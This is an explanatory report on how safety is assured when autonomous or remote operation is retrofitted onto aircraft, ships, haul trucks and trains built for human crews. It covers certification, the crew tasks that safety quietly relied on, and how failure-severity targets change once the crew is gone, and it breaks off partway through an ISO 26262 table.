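# Safety assurance for autonomy retrofitted onto aircraft, ships and machines built for human crews

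## What does retrofitting autonomy mean, and how are crewed machines shown to be safe?

Most aircraft, ships, trucks and work machines in service today have a cockpit, bridge or cab for a human operator. The engineers who argued that these machines were safe relied on the operator to use the controls and instruments well. A legacy platform is an existing vehicle or machine whose controls, systems and safety evidence assume a human operator. A retrofit, or conversion, adds autonomous or remote operation to a legacy platform. The owner may convert a machine that has worked for years, or a manufacturer may build new copies of an old design with autonomy included.

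Daleo (2026) reported in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small utility aircraft modified by Reliable Robotics, had begun automated gate-to-gate flights at Albuquerque's main airport. The Japanese passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto sails with an autonomous navigation system, and open-pit mines carry ore in driverless haul trucks whose designs originally included a driver's cab.

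### How much of the crew leaves

Conversions differ in how many people they remove from the machine and in what the remaining people can still do. In the mildest case, the machine steers, lands or brakes itself for part of the job while a qualified person on board sits at the controls and can take over.

An optionally crewed machine, such as an optionally piloted aircraft, can operate with or without a crew on board. Allowing both requires extra proof of safety. In *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, a white paper from a committee of the standards body ASTM, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) write that the maker should demonstrate automatic thrust control under both onboard and remote piloting, and that handing control from one to the other may need its own criteria.

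In remote supervision with nobody on board, a qualified person called a remote operator supervises or controls the machine from elsewhere, using only information from the sensors and data link. Under full autonomy, no one supervises in real time. The machine must handle problems itself or enter a fallback state, a predefined condition, such as stopped or at anchor, for when it can no longer operate as intended.

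The word "autonomous" can describe more than one of these cases. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) reports that the system at Albuquerque flew the Caravan with a safety pilot on board and a second pilot supervising from more than 700 miles away. It also reports that the first approval Reliable Robotics expects to win keeps a pilot in the cockpit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies the automation of individual tasks and avoids calling whole aircraft autonomous. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), assistive automation helps the pilot with a task but cannot perform it alone. Supervised automation performs the task while a pilot monitors it, ready to step in. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs but may not work in all conditions, so the pilot must be able to do the task when it cannot.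 Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no way to do the task, so it must behave properly in every condition it can meet. A single converted aircraft may mix these categories, for example with autonomous engine control and supervised landing. An approval therefore has to establish both where the people are and, for each task, whether they can still act.

Shipping has moved the same way. gCaptain, a maritime news site, lists four degrees of autonomy that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used when it reviewed its rules: seafarers on board with decision support, remote control with seafarers still on board, remote control with no crew, and a ship whose own systems decide. The IMO's safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code), adopted in May 2026, defines "modes of operation" instead. Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime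 Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a ship may change mode between phases of one voyage, and the provisions apply to each autonomous or remote function even where people on board handle the rest. A ship comes under the Code if the technology augments or replaces something the crew would otherwise do, not simply because it has more automation.

### Why owners convert

The best-documented reason for converting an existing aircraft design is regulatory. Cook and colleagues note that a retrofit can reuse compliance already shown for the certified aircraft, and that its maker can keep using onboard test pilots to help show the rest. An aircraft designed from scratch has to rely much more on uncrewed demonstration. Several contributors to their white paper work for firms that have retrofitted aircraft to certify, including Reliable Robotics, so they have an interest in a generous reading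 of the rules. However, US law on changed designs supports their position on reusing earlier compliance.

The other reasons are commercial. Airframes and hulls last for decades, and scrapping a sound one to buy a purpose-built replacement wastes most of its remaining value. An owner who converts it also keeps the engines, the spare parts and the mechanics who know them. Where pilots, ships' officers or drivers are scarce, owners may hope to get more work from the people available. That depends on how far the conversion goes, because automation that assists an onboard crew may not make the crew smaller. Nexithon Technologies reports that the chief executive of Reliable Robotics expects the first approval in 18 to 24 months but pilot-free operation in no less than three years, so any labour saving would come later than the first approval.

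### How authorities approve a crewed machine

A civil aviation authority approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The authority and the applicant first agree on a certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. For small aeroplanes in the United States, these rules come from Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations, which since 2017 has mostly stated the outcomes a design must achieve without prescribing how. Cook and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the aircraft adequately protect its occupants in an emergency landing, which could be met with seat belts and harnesses or with airbags. The means of compliance are the specific criteria the chosen solution must satisfy, often taken from an industry standard. The applicant then picks methods of compliance, the tests and analyses that show the criteria are met.

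A company that wants to make a major change to an aircraft design that already has a type certificate can usually apply for a supplemental type certificate instead of certifying the whole design again. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, a company that does not hold the original certificate must do this unless the change is so large that it needs a new type certificate. The original holder can choose to amend its own certificate instead. A supplemental certificate consists of the approval of the change and the type certificate previously issued, so the old approval is legally part of the new one. However, meeting the old rules may not be enough. FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that the applicant must show that the altered product meets the requirements that the regulations specify for changed designs, and an FAA order (2017) sets out how to determine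 which requirements apply.

Pilots still need their own qualifications, and commercial operators still need approval for their procedures and training. The FAA holds the manufacturer responsible for making systems that perform their intended function, and the pilot responsible for conducting a particular flight safely with those systems in that day's conditions.

For a ship, the approving authority is the flag state, the country whose flag it flies. The central rules are in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). A flag state can send its own officers to survey a ship or, as IMO's *Recognized Organizations* sets out, entrust surveys to organisations that it recognises and must oversee. Much of this work is done by classification societies, independent bodies that publish technical rules for ships' structures, machinery and control systems, approve a ship's plans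 against them, and survey the ship during construction and throughout its service. The same society may therefore issue a ship both a class certificate under its own rules and a statutory certificate on behalf of the state. IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022) traces the practice to London insurers who, some 250 years ago, wanted an independent view of a ship's condition before insuring it.

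SOLAS requires ships to carry a sufficient crew and provides for a document that sets the minimum, as Maritime NZ's *Minimum safe crewing requirements on NZ SOLAS ships* explains. Under IMO's *Principles of minimum Safe Manning*, that minimum depends on the number of qualified and experienced seafarers the ship needs to be safe. The company proposes a crew, and the flag state checks that it has the numbers and grades to do the required tasks. Under *Annex 3* to those principles, the company must submit a new proposal when it changes machinery, equipment or operation in a way that may affect safe manning. A conversion that moves a watchkeeper's task into software is likely to be such a change.

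Work machines on private sites seldom go through anything comparable to type certification. Their manufacturers rely on functional-safety standards, which cover the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, such as an interlock that stops a crane before it overloads. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades each safety function from 1 to 4, with higher grades permitting a lower rate of dangerous failures. The IMO also lists it among the references for assessing the risks of autonomous ships. Even a haul truck with excellent brakes is unsafe unless the employer also assesses the site's hazards, trains the drivers and keeps people on foot out of the machine's path.

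### Claim, argument and evidence

Complying with a list of rules works well for familiar kinds of machine. For unfamiliar ones, engineers in several industries write an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) describes this as common practice in the nuclear, defence and rail industries, and as a departure from certifying a system because its developers followed a prescribed process.

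In an invented example, the claim is that a loaded haul truck will stop safely if its main brakes fail on the ramp out of a particular mine. The argument is that the driver will feel the loss of braking, apply the secondary brake and, if the truck still gains speed, steer into an escape lane. The evidence is a test in which the secondary brake held a fully loaded truck on that gradient, a survey of the escape lanes, and records of the drivers' emergency training. Without a driver, the brake test and the survey remain valid, but the claim is no longer supported, because there is no evidence that anything will detect the brake failure and respond to it.

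The UK Military Aviation Authority also requires an explicit argument in *Air System Safety Cases*, its regulation for military aircraft. It warns that evidence without argument is "unexplained and therefore meaningless", however much of it there is. The regulation also lists events that should prompt the owner of a safety case to review it, including a design change in service, a new operating context and a material change to the argument. A conversion that removes the crew is likely to involve all three.

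### How a hazard analysis ranks failures

Much of the evidence in such a case comes from hazard analysis. In aviation, this begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function of the aircraft can fail. A function may be lost, or it may be performed wrongly or at the wrong moment, which may be worse. The assessment ranks each failure by its worst credible effect as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. Each rank sets a safety target, and a system safety analysis then has to show that the design meets it.

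In Cook and colleagues' figures for small aircraft, a Minor failure condition has a target of 10⁻³ and a Catastrophic one a target of 10⁻⁷. Aviation practice states these as probabilities per flight hour. For a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year, or 100,000 hours in all, the Minor target allows about 100 occurrences a year:

100,000 × 10⁻³ = 100

The Catastrophic target allows 0.01 a year, or one in a century:

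100,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.01

Each target applies to a single failure condition, and an aircraft has many. The rank also determines how much the manufacturer must spend. A system that may fail once in a thousand hours can be a single ordinary unit, while one that may fail only once in ten million hours usually needs duplicated hardware and far more rigorous development.

The arithmetic covers only the machine, but "not all risk mitigation comes from design", according to slides from a 2022 workshop at NASA. When analysts ranked failures on a crewed aircraft, they could rate a failure as less severe because they could count on the pilot to intervene.

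### A machine and its crew

Blanks, Cook and colleagues, in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, distinguish design assurance, which makes an aircraft safe through its design and construction, from operational safety assurance, which relies on procedures, training and crew decisions. They expect parts of the two to blend as software takes over those decisions. According to the FAA, aircraft occasionally meet conditions that their designers and operators did not plan for, and the pilot then has to manage with whatever is available. Rules for ships also depend on a crew. The IMO developed its earlier rules on the basis that a minimum crew would be on board, according to the preamble to the MASS Code. For autonomous ships, the goal set out in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) is the level of safety expected of a conventional, crewed ship.

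The approval that comes with a Caravan, a ferry or a haul truck therefore covered the machine together with a competent crew, and a conversion changes who or what operates it. Cook and colleagues argue that existing rules can still serve for uncrewed aircraft, because each rule addresses a hazard that is the same wherever the pilot sits. They also found the word "pilot" both in rules about what a person must see and do and in rules that the structure or aerodynamics can satisfy alone, so a rule's wording is a poor guide to whether the original proof of compliance depended on a pilot being aboard.

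## What did the safety of these machines depend on the crew to do?

Besides the visible work of steering, flying or braking, crews notice faults and work out their causes, operate equipment by hand when the automatic controls fail, inspect and repair the machine, warn people nearby, and decide what to do when no procedure fits. Regulators and manufacturers wrote some of these tasks into rules and manuals, but nobody wrote down the others, because every earlier machine of the kind had someone aboard who did them as a matter of course.

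### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Shipping has an unusually explicit account of how crews used their senses to detect hazards, because shipowners began moving engineers out of the engine room decades ago. Under IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), an engine room counts as unattended when the engineer on watch can no longer use sight, smell, touch and hearing there to detect the start of a hazard. The recommendation applied to new cargo ships and to retrofits that began after its adoption. To make up for the absent engineer, it called for instruments that included fire detectors for every part of the space, alarms for water collecting in the bilge wells at the bottom of the hull, and, for diesel engines, detectors for the oil mist that can contribute to a crankcase explosion. Ships with automatic bilge pumps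 also needed a way to indicate that a pump was running more often than expected. An engineer in the room might have heard the repeated starts, but with no engineer and no indicator, the pump could hide a growing leak by keeping the water down.

Engineers still use their senses alongside such alarms. Michailidis, Barlow and colleagues report in *Enhance Engine Room Diagnostics Through Audio-Focused VR Simulation* that marine engineers listen for changes in pumps, filters and generators, and commonly distrust the control data because of false alarms and wrong sensor readings. The researchers recorded the engine room of a working ferry, built a virtual copy of it, and mixed the sounds of failing parts into the recordings. Seven engineers with an average of 27 years' experience then made a routine check of the virtual room, using gauge readings, sound, and vibration from a device worn on the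 back. Each worked through one of four scenarios, two of which contained a fault. All seven judged correctly whether something was wrong and where. One said that a change in the noise tells you something is wrong even when pressures and temperatures are fine.

The test had no comparison group working from gauges alone, and the researchers created the fault sounds themselves, so it cannot show how many real faults engineers hear before an instrument registers them. It does suggest that microphones could relay some of what the engineer used to hear, though the team could not precisely reproduce smell, heat or whole-body vibration.

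Noticing a fault is easier than diagnosing it. Only three of the seven engineers named the exact type of failure, and the others said they would have to investigate further. On a crewed ship, investigating means walking over to the pump, putting a hand on the casing and perhaps opening it. A pilot whose engine stops also needs to know the cause, because restarting makes sense if the engine was drawing from an empty tank but may be dangerous if a fuel line has broken.

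Trucks also depend on their drivers to notice faults. Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the Swedish truck maker Scania, describes how faults become harder to detect without a driver. Software may register a short circuit in the infotainment system at once, but with no driver to smell smoke, only a well-placed sensor can establish that the short circuit has started a fire. Drivers also hear sirens, so an automated truck may need microphones to locate an approaching ambulance. Mohan concludes that a manufacturer cannot simply reuse the old truck's systems as off-the-shelf parts, because its engineers have to analyse them again for faults that a driver used to notice and may have to add new kinds of sensors.

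That is a lot of analysis for a machine as complex as a truck. One 2013 Scania truck had about 1,400 functional elements with about 15,000 communication dependencies between them. The designer may also be tempted to replace one assumption with another. In Mohan's example, the designer assumes that every emergency vehicle will broadcast its position by radio, which would make the microphones unnecessary. The truck would then depend on equipment in vehicles that its manufacturer does not control.

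Mohan argues the point from examples and does not count how many faults drivers catch. The thesis analyses only faults that affect the truck's movement and excludes fires from burnt fuses. Its method therefore does not cover the smell of smoke, its best-known example of a warning sign that would go undetected without a driver.

### Acting by hand

Crews also have to operate equipment themselves when its power or automation fails. Safety under the 1971 recommendation depended heavily on this. Engineers had to be able to control pressures, temperatures and liquid levels manually if the automation failed, and to manoeuvre the main engine locally. If the engine's remote control failed, the propeller had to keep its set speed and direction until somebody took over in the engine room. Designers had to place the controls for valves open to the sea where a person would have time to reach and operate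 them as water came in.

These measures rested on a stated assumption that qualified people were available to answer alarms. The flag state also had to ensure that the ship carried enough people to return to manned operation if an essential alarm or control failed. A long record of running the engine room unattended therefore shows that a ship can operate without an engineer in the room, but it is little evidence of whether the ship can operate without engineers on board.

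A pilot on board can pull a circuit breaker to cut the power to a smoking radio, or use a fire extinguisher. Cook and colleagues point out that a hand-operated extinguisher is useless in an aircraft with nobody aboard. They leave open whether a remotely operated aircraft with passengers should carry one for the passengers to use. For uncrewed aircraft in general, they expect onboard sensors and systems to take over more of the emergency work.

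### Inspecting and mending

A driver walking round a truck can see that a tyre is worn. Mohan includes tread depth among the things that designers must find a way to assure before automated driving begins, although tyres are not directly related to the driving software. Worn tread changes how the truck brakes and corners, so the software's commands may no longer have the effect its designers expected.

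Ship crews check the instruments that now monitor machinery in their place. DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces*, guidance from a large classification society, explains that a surveyor cannot test every sensor and alarm during the annual survey. The crew test them periodically and keep records, which the surveyor uses to decide what to test in person. An owner who removes the crew loses the engineers who would notice a fault unaided and who check that the alarms work.

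Crews then repair much of what they find. According to *Identifying and eliminating weak points in ship's machinery plants*, most research on autonomous ships covers navigation, communication and cyber security, and often neglects engine-room maintenance, even though every ship has several crew members whose only job is to keep the engine room running. A cargo ship can be weeks from port. If nobody aboard can change a clogged filter or tighten a leaking joint, the machinery has to run for the whole voyage without attention or have enough spare capacity to keep working if a part fails.

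### Warning and talking to other people

Some of the crew's duties protect people outside the machine. *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice from the US federal truck-safety regulator, FMCSA, sets out the rules for a driver who stops on a road or its shoulder. The driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, place warning devices such as reflective triangles in front of and behind the truck. A truck with nobody in it cannot put these devices out, so Aurora, which operates automated trucks, proposed flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead.

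FMCSA (2024) turned down an earlier request from Aurora and the self-driving company Waymo to use warning beacons instead of triangles. The agency later allowed the beacons under a temporary waiver, and Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports that it granted a five-year exemption in October 2026. Aurora's evidence included three months in which 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and none had a collision while stopped with the beacons on. However, the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total, far too short to reveal a difference in a rare kind of crash. Aurora also submitted a study sponsored by Waymo and one of its own. It argued that triangles can blow over and that placing them puts a person in or beside live traffic.

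In a public comment quoted by the trucking news site CDLLife, a small fleet owner objected that warning triangles need no power and stay visible after a total electrical failure. The objection is a good one, because an electrical failure may be the reason the truck has stopped. Whatever replaces the driver and triangle therefore needs some way to work without the truck's electrical system, such as its own battery.

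Train drivers do communication work that is harder to see. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) presents three related studies done before the Helsinki metro's planned conversion to driverless trains with remote monitoring. Besides operating the trains and their doors, the drivers were a significant link between the people who run and use the metro. They also anticipated and interpreted events around the train. The researchers concluded that a conversion that ignored these roles could affect service and raise safety issues. They made this prediction before any conversion, so it does not show how much harm would follow.

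### Pilots in the rules for small aeroplanes

The most systematic study of which assumptions about the crew were written into the rules comes from aviation. Cook and colleagues, writing for ASTM's committee AC377, listed 32 provisions in the Part 23 rules that mention or imply a pilot or flightcrew. Thirteen (41%) concern information passing to or from the crew, seven (22%) concern aerodynamics and handling, and three (9%) concern onboard emergencies, all of them fires. The other nine deal with structure, system design, and whether the aircraft performs repeatably and as its manual states.

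The proportions describe only the wording of the rules. A provision on cockpit lighting counts for as much as one on engine fires, so the proportions do not measure how much safety came from each kind of crew task. The sorting is still useful to a company planning a conversion, because removing the pilot affects each group of rules differently. An aircraft's stability comes from its shape and control system, so the maker still has to demonstrate it. Whether the information rules apply depends on who, if anyone, has the related duty. If a function is fully automatic and nobody on board has a duty connected with it, Cook and colleagues consider that the information rules do not apply to the aircraft for that function. If a remote pilot has the duty, the same requirements may apply to the control station on the ground.

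Three entries in the appendix illustrate what a rule still protects without a pilot.

The provision on stalls, 23.2150(e)(2), is meant to prevent crashes from spins. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and a spin can follow, in which the aircraft rotates as it falls. A crash is just as dangerous to people on the ground when no one is aboard. Most uncrewed aircraft have envelope protection, software that keeps them away from dangerous speeds and angles, and the maker can use flight tests and analysis to show that it prevents spins. Without this protection, the maker has to show that the automatic control system can handle the motion in a spin.

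The fire provisions change more. One of them, 23.2325(f)(1), is meant to let the pilot put out a fire without leaving the seat to find and unstow an extinguisher. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot but still has to survive the fire, so the maker would test an automatic system on the ground to show that it detects and suppresses fire. The provision on engine fires, 23.2440(f)(1), extends firefighting to places beyond the pilot's reach and view, and with no pilot aboard, every fire zone is out of reach.

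The third entry, 23.2425(b), concerns recovery from a stopped engine. Cook and colleagues read it as requiring some means on board by which a pilot can command the engine to stop and restart, wherever the command comes from. They acknowledge that controlling an engine remotely raises cybersecurity concerns, but treat whether it is wise as a separate question from whether it complies. They also deal separately with the functions that carry out a shutdown or restart. A maker could thus satisfy this provision with an engine that restarts reliably on command, and still have to prove elsewhere that something or someone will give the command at the right moment, a decision the pilot made on the crewed aircraft.

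### Judgement, and who vouches for it

Part 23 covers the aircraft but not pilot qualifications, which fall under other rules. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, examined the same division in the US Navy. Before naval personnel fly a new aircraft or use a new system, specialists at Naval Air Systems Command review the engineering evidence in their technical areas. The resulting clearance certifies that a qualified pilot can complete the aircraft's mission safely.

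The Navy qualifies pilots differently, through what Costello calls "a trust process". Pilots must log a minimum number of flight hours and show that they know the procedures. Their commanding officer designates them fully qualified only after coming to trust their decisions in abnormal conditions.

As a result, the aircraft's engineering file contains evidence that it behaves properly when a good pilot flies it, but none about what makes the pilot's decisions good. A company that replaces the pilot with software can reuse the load tests on the wing and the endurance tests on the engine, but it has no equivalent tests of judgement to reuse because the engineers never had to produce any. Costello found in 2020 that no method existed for certifying an autonomous aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

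Costello also analysed flight tests of a system for landing a helicopter autonomously in unprepared places, with a safety pilot on board. Part of this task is easy to write down, such as the checks Navy pilots make of a landing zone's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the power available. Costello turned these checks into a formal specification. The system landed successfully under controlled conditions, and once in a full brownout, when dust hides the ground, but it could not complete the task in conditions that nobody had anticipated. On a flight in January 2018, its picture of the surroundings was wrong, and it would have flown through trees if the safety pilot had not taken control. On another flight, it rejected a landing place that the safety pilot considered suitable.

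Perception software has improved since those flights, so they are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. Even if the software were excellent, the evidence would still be missing, because the old approval could not supply a record for it.

Costello contrasts the Navy's reliance on a commander's trust with civilian practice, where authorities license pilots, ships' officers and drivers largely through training, examinations and practical tests. But a civilian test also samples only a little of what the person will have to do. A driving examiner does not check whether the candidate understands that a child may follow a ball into the road, because nearly everyone old enough to drive understands this. Drivers also need general experience to interpret a cyclist's conflicting hand signals, an example Mohan gives. If software passes the same test, the examiner has no grounds to assume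 it has the same general understanding.

### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

An analyst can find the written assumptions by searching the rules, manuals and hazard analyses for every action assigned to the crew. Finding the unwritten ones requires studying the work itself. One approach is task analysis, which breaks a job down into what the worker has to perceive, decide and do, and identifies what each step achieves. The Helsinki researchers used a version called core-task analysis. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* describes how they interviewed people, observed the work in the field and then held a workshop, which revealed contributions by drivers that a description of the train's controls would have missed.

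Interviews alone may not be enough, because skilled people are not always aware of what they do. Michailidis and colleagues describe engineers' use of sound as partly subconscious. One of their participants began talking more loudly on entering the virtual engine room, as engineers do in a real one, but was unaware of it when asked about it afterwards. The researchers therefore had participants think aloud during the test while an observer noted what they did, and interviewed them later.

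The choice of interviewees also matters. *The MASS Human Element* (2023), a study by the International Transport Workers' Federation and two Korean maritime institutes, argues that research on autonomous ships has largely neglected the seafarer's role. Its interviews were with seafarers' organisations and were largely about policy, training and consultation. Such interviews can reveal concerns that engineers have overlooked, but a conversion team would still need to talk to the people who stand watch on the particular ship.

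Crews also have expectations that contribute little to safety. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes automatic taxiing with gentler acceleration and braking than human pilots use. The flight-test engineers thought the system was performing as it should, but a test pilot could find it unsatisfactory and take over out of impatience. The researchers inferred these reactions afterwards from tests designed for other purposes, so the account is tentative. The example suggests asking, for each thing the crew did, what harm would follow if nobody did it.

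Analysts can find some unwritten work only by looking beyond the vehicle. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation of automatic train operation that involved people in several roles. The workload of traffic and network controllers rose because the information from the automated trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures.

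Analysts can check what people remember against incident and maintenance reports. For each defect in a maintenance log, they can ask whether an alarm or a person found it first. If no alarm came first, that suggests the crew relied on a sense the converted machine will lack. Reports of incidents that ended without harm are particularly useful because they may record actions that no procedure mentions, such as an improvised repair, a valve operated by hand or a call to another ship. However, these records undercount the crew's contribution because people seldom report a fault they fixed in a minute.

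Mohan's method at Scania required architects to record their assumptions and reasons so that others could review them. It drew partly on the truck's diagnostic specifications, which link each detectable fault to its effects and to the monitor that detects it. In case studies with senior architects, the method uncovered inadequacies that earlier, less systematic work had missed. However, the diagnostic specifications cannot list faults that only the driver detected.

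Analysts do not yet have a method for knowing when the search is complete. Cook and colleagues say it is hard to prove that an uncrewed aircraft's list of functions is complete and correct, given the variety of conditions it may meet and the assumptions about what an onboard crew would have done. They found no industry guidelines for handling that variety.

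## What happens to the hazard analysis when the crew is removed?

Removing the crew may make a failure they could have dealt with far more harmful, even if its cause and frequency stay the same. The analyst then has to rank the failure as more severe, and the evidence that was enough for the old ranking may fall well short of what the new one requires.

### From Minor to Catastrophic

Suppose a small aeroplane's autopilot disconnects during level cruise in clear weather. The pilot then flies by hand, which slightly increases the workload, so an analyst might rank the failure as Minor. If the aircraft has no pilot and no backup, the same failure leaves it uncontrolled.

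Cook and colleagues give the arithmetic for such a change without naming a particular failure. The failure starts as Minor because the pilot can intervene, and its target is 10⁻³. Without the pilot it may, in the worst case, become Catastrophic, with a target of 10⁻⁷:

10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 10⁴

The failure now has to be 10,000 times rarer, or four orders of magnitude.

The target of 10⁻⁷ is an average probability per flight hour for Class II aircraft, one of four classes with different targets for Catastrophic failures. Cook and colleagues state neither the unit nor the class, but both appear in the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which the agency still lists as active guidance. Engineers calculate the average probability by predicting how many times the failure will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type, then dividing by the total hours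 those aircraft will fly.

| Class | Typical aircraft | Minor target | Catastrophic target | How many times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, 6,000 lb or less | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| II | Several piston engines, or turbine power, 6,000 lb or less | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
| IV | Commuter aircraft | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 |

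Reliable Robotics converted a Cessna Caravan, which has a single turbine engine and weighs more than 8,000 lb fully loaded. Those features would typically put it in Class III, where the same change of rank would make the target 100,000 times stricter.

A higher rank also changes the kind of proof the applicant needs. Under the FAA guidance, engineers can usually address a Minor failure by appraising the design and installation, using judgement rather than calculation, so the old safety file may contain no failure rate for the part. For a Catastrophic failure, they generally need a numerical analysis as well, and they must show that no single failure can cause it. A lone autopilot would fail that test however reliable it was, so the converted aircraft needs a second means of control. The FAA grades the rigour of software development from D up to A. The main system's level rises from D to C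 in a Class II aircraft, and to A in a commuter aircraft.

### Severity when nobody is aboard

The severity ranks are defined partly by how a failure affects the crew. In the FAA's definitions, a Minor failure involves crew actions that are within the crew's capabilities, while Major and Hazardous failures depend partly on how much harder the crew has to work. A Catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several occupants, or to kill or incapacitate a member of the flight crew. ASTM's practice for small aircraft defines Catastrophic almost identically. Read literally, these definitions would mean that no failure of an empty aircraft could be Catastrophic, even if it killed many people on the ground.

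EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015), a special condition from the EU's aviation safety agency, rewrites the failure-severity scale for the lightest class of type-certified remotely piloted aircraft with nobody on board. It defines a Catastrophic failure as one expected to cause at least one death, wherever the person is, and measures workload by its effect on the remote crew. Losing the aircraft is Hazardous rather than Catastrophic if the applicant can reasonably expect that nobody will die. An applicant may plan emergency crash sites to reduce the severity of a failure if it shows that using them will not create unacceptable risks.

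How severe a crash is then depends on where it happens. Clothier and Wu (2012), in *A Review of System Safety Failure Probability Objectives for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, estimated deaths on the ground from uncrewed aircraft that only just met the targets in a 2011 draft by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. They took the draft to allow a Predator B, a military aircraft of nearly five tonnes, one catastrophic failure of any kind per 100,000 flight hours. General aviation in the United States, which includes private flying, kills about 8.4 people on the ground per 100 million flight hours. To do no worse, a Predator B crash could kill on average no more than:

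8.4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.0084 people

In the model, crashes exceed that average wherever more than about 13 people live per square kilometre. Such places make up 0.56% of Australia's land but hold 94% of its population. The model counts everyone in the aircraft's path as killed and does not account for buildings, so it probably overstates the danger in towns. Even so, a single rank for loss of control cannot be right for both a desert and a suburb.

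Removing the crew can also lower a failure's severity rank. An exhaust leak into the cockpit is Catastrophic if it incapacitates the only pilot, but may be harmless if the cockpit is empty. For an optionally piloted aircraft, the analyst would have to rank each failure with and without people on board, and design for the worse result.

### Tightening every target or ranking each failure again

Some have suggested a simpler remedy: making every target stricter by the same factor. The target for a Catastrophic failure might go from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. Cook and colleagues reject this as arbitrary. They argue that the existing process already compensates for the pilot's absence, provided analysts rank each failure again without counting on the pilot. They also object that a uniform change would unbalance the "safety continuum", under which regulators match the strictness of their requirements to the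 type of aircraft and the risk.

The autopilot example supports them. Tightening its target tenfold, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, would still let it disconnect 1,000 times as often as the Class II target for a Catastrophic failure allows. Some other failures were already Catastrophic on the crewed aircraft because the pilot could do nothing about them. Removing the pilot does not make these failures worse, but the manufacturer would still have to make them ten times rarer.

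However, there can be a good reason to tighten the targets, and re-ranking may create it. The FAA derived its figures from accident records. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 lb had about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. The FAA assumed that an aircraft has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

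10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶

The Class I target of 10⁻⁶ for each Catastrophic failure assumes that an aircraft has about ten of them, for a total of 10⁻⁵. If removing the pilot moves 30 more failures into the Catastrophic rank, forty failures at 10⁻⁶ each add up to 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the total that the FAA intended. Each would need a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the original total. Under FAA guidance, an aircraft with considerably more than ten such conditions may need lower probabilities, and EASA requires an applicant to consult it early if the assumption of about ten does not hold. Cook and colleagues' statement that there is no need to make Catastrophic events less likely is therefore safe only while their number stays near ten. A company that ranks its failures again should count the Catastrophic ones afterwards.

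The 2011 JARUS draft shows how much this assumption matters. It allowed for 100 catastrophic conditions in the automation that replaces the pilot, which made its targets for small aeroplanes ten times stricter than the FAA's. Clothier and Wu thought these targets were probably too strict because the draft had also kept the FAA's one-tenth share, which represents accidents caused by aircraft systems. But the automation was doing the pilot's job, and pilots' decisions cause most accidents. By 2015, EASA had returned to about ten conditions in a text based largely on later work by JARUS. Its target for very light aircraft was 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁷ in the 2011 draft.

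EUROCAE's *UAS / RPAS Airworthiness Certification "1309" System Safety Objectives and Assessment Criteria* (2013) records years of debate in the European standards body's working group of manufacturers, authorities and researchers over how to compare uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones. Some members wanted uncrewed aircraft to match crewed ones on accident rates, others wanted them to match on actual harm to people on the ground, and others doubted that the two were comparable at all. The group recommended setting an acceptable rate of deaths on the ground and deriving the technical targets from it. Its example was one death per million flight hours, the same limit that EASA (2025) uses in its method for assessing drone operations.

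The result of re-ranking also depends on how much credit the analyst gives to whoever replaces the pilot. Under EASA's special condition, the analyst may assign a probability of one to the remote crew performing a task correctly, once an evaluation has found the task reasonable. The crew must have enough time and information, and the task must not require exceptional skill. If the analyst assumes that the remote pilot never fails, many failures will keep the ranks they had with a pilot on board.

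### Brakes and steering without a driver

Road vehicles have the same problem, but the calculation is different. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity goes up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure goes up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avert the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. The three grades determine the ASIL, from A to D. The table below shows the results for S3, where QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

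| Exposure | C1: easy to control | C2 | C3: hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
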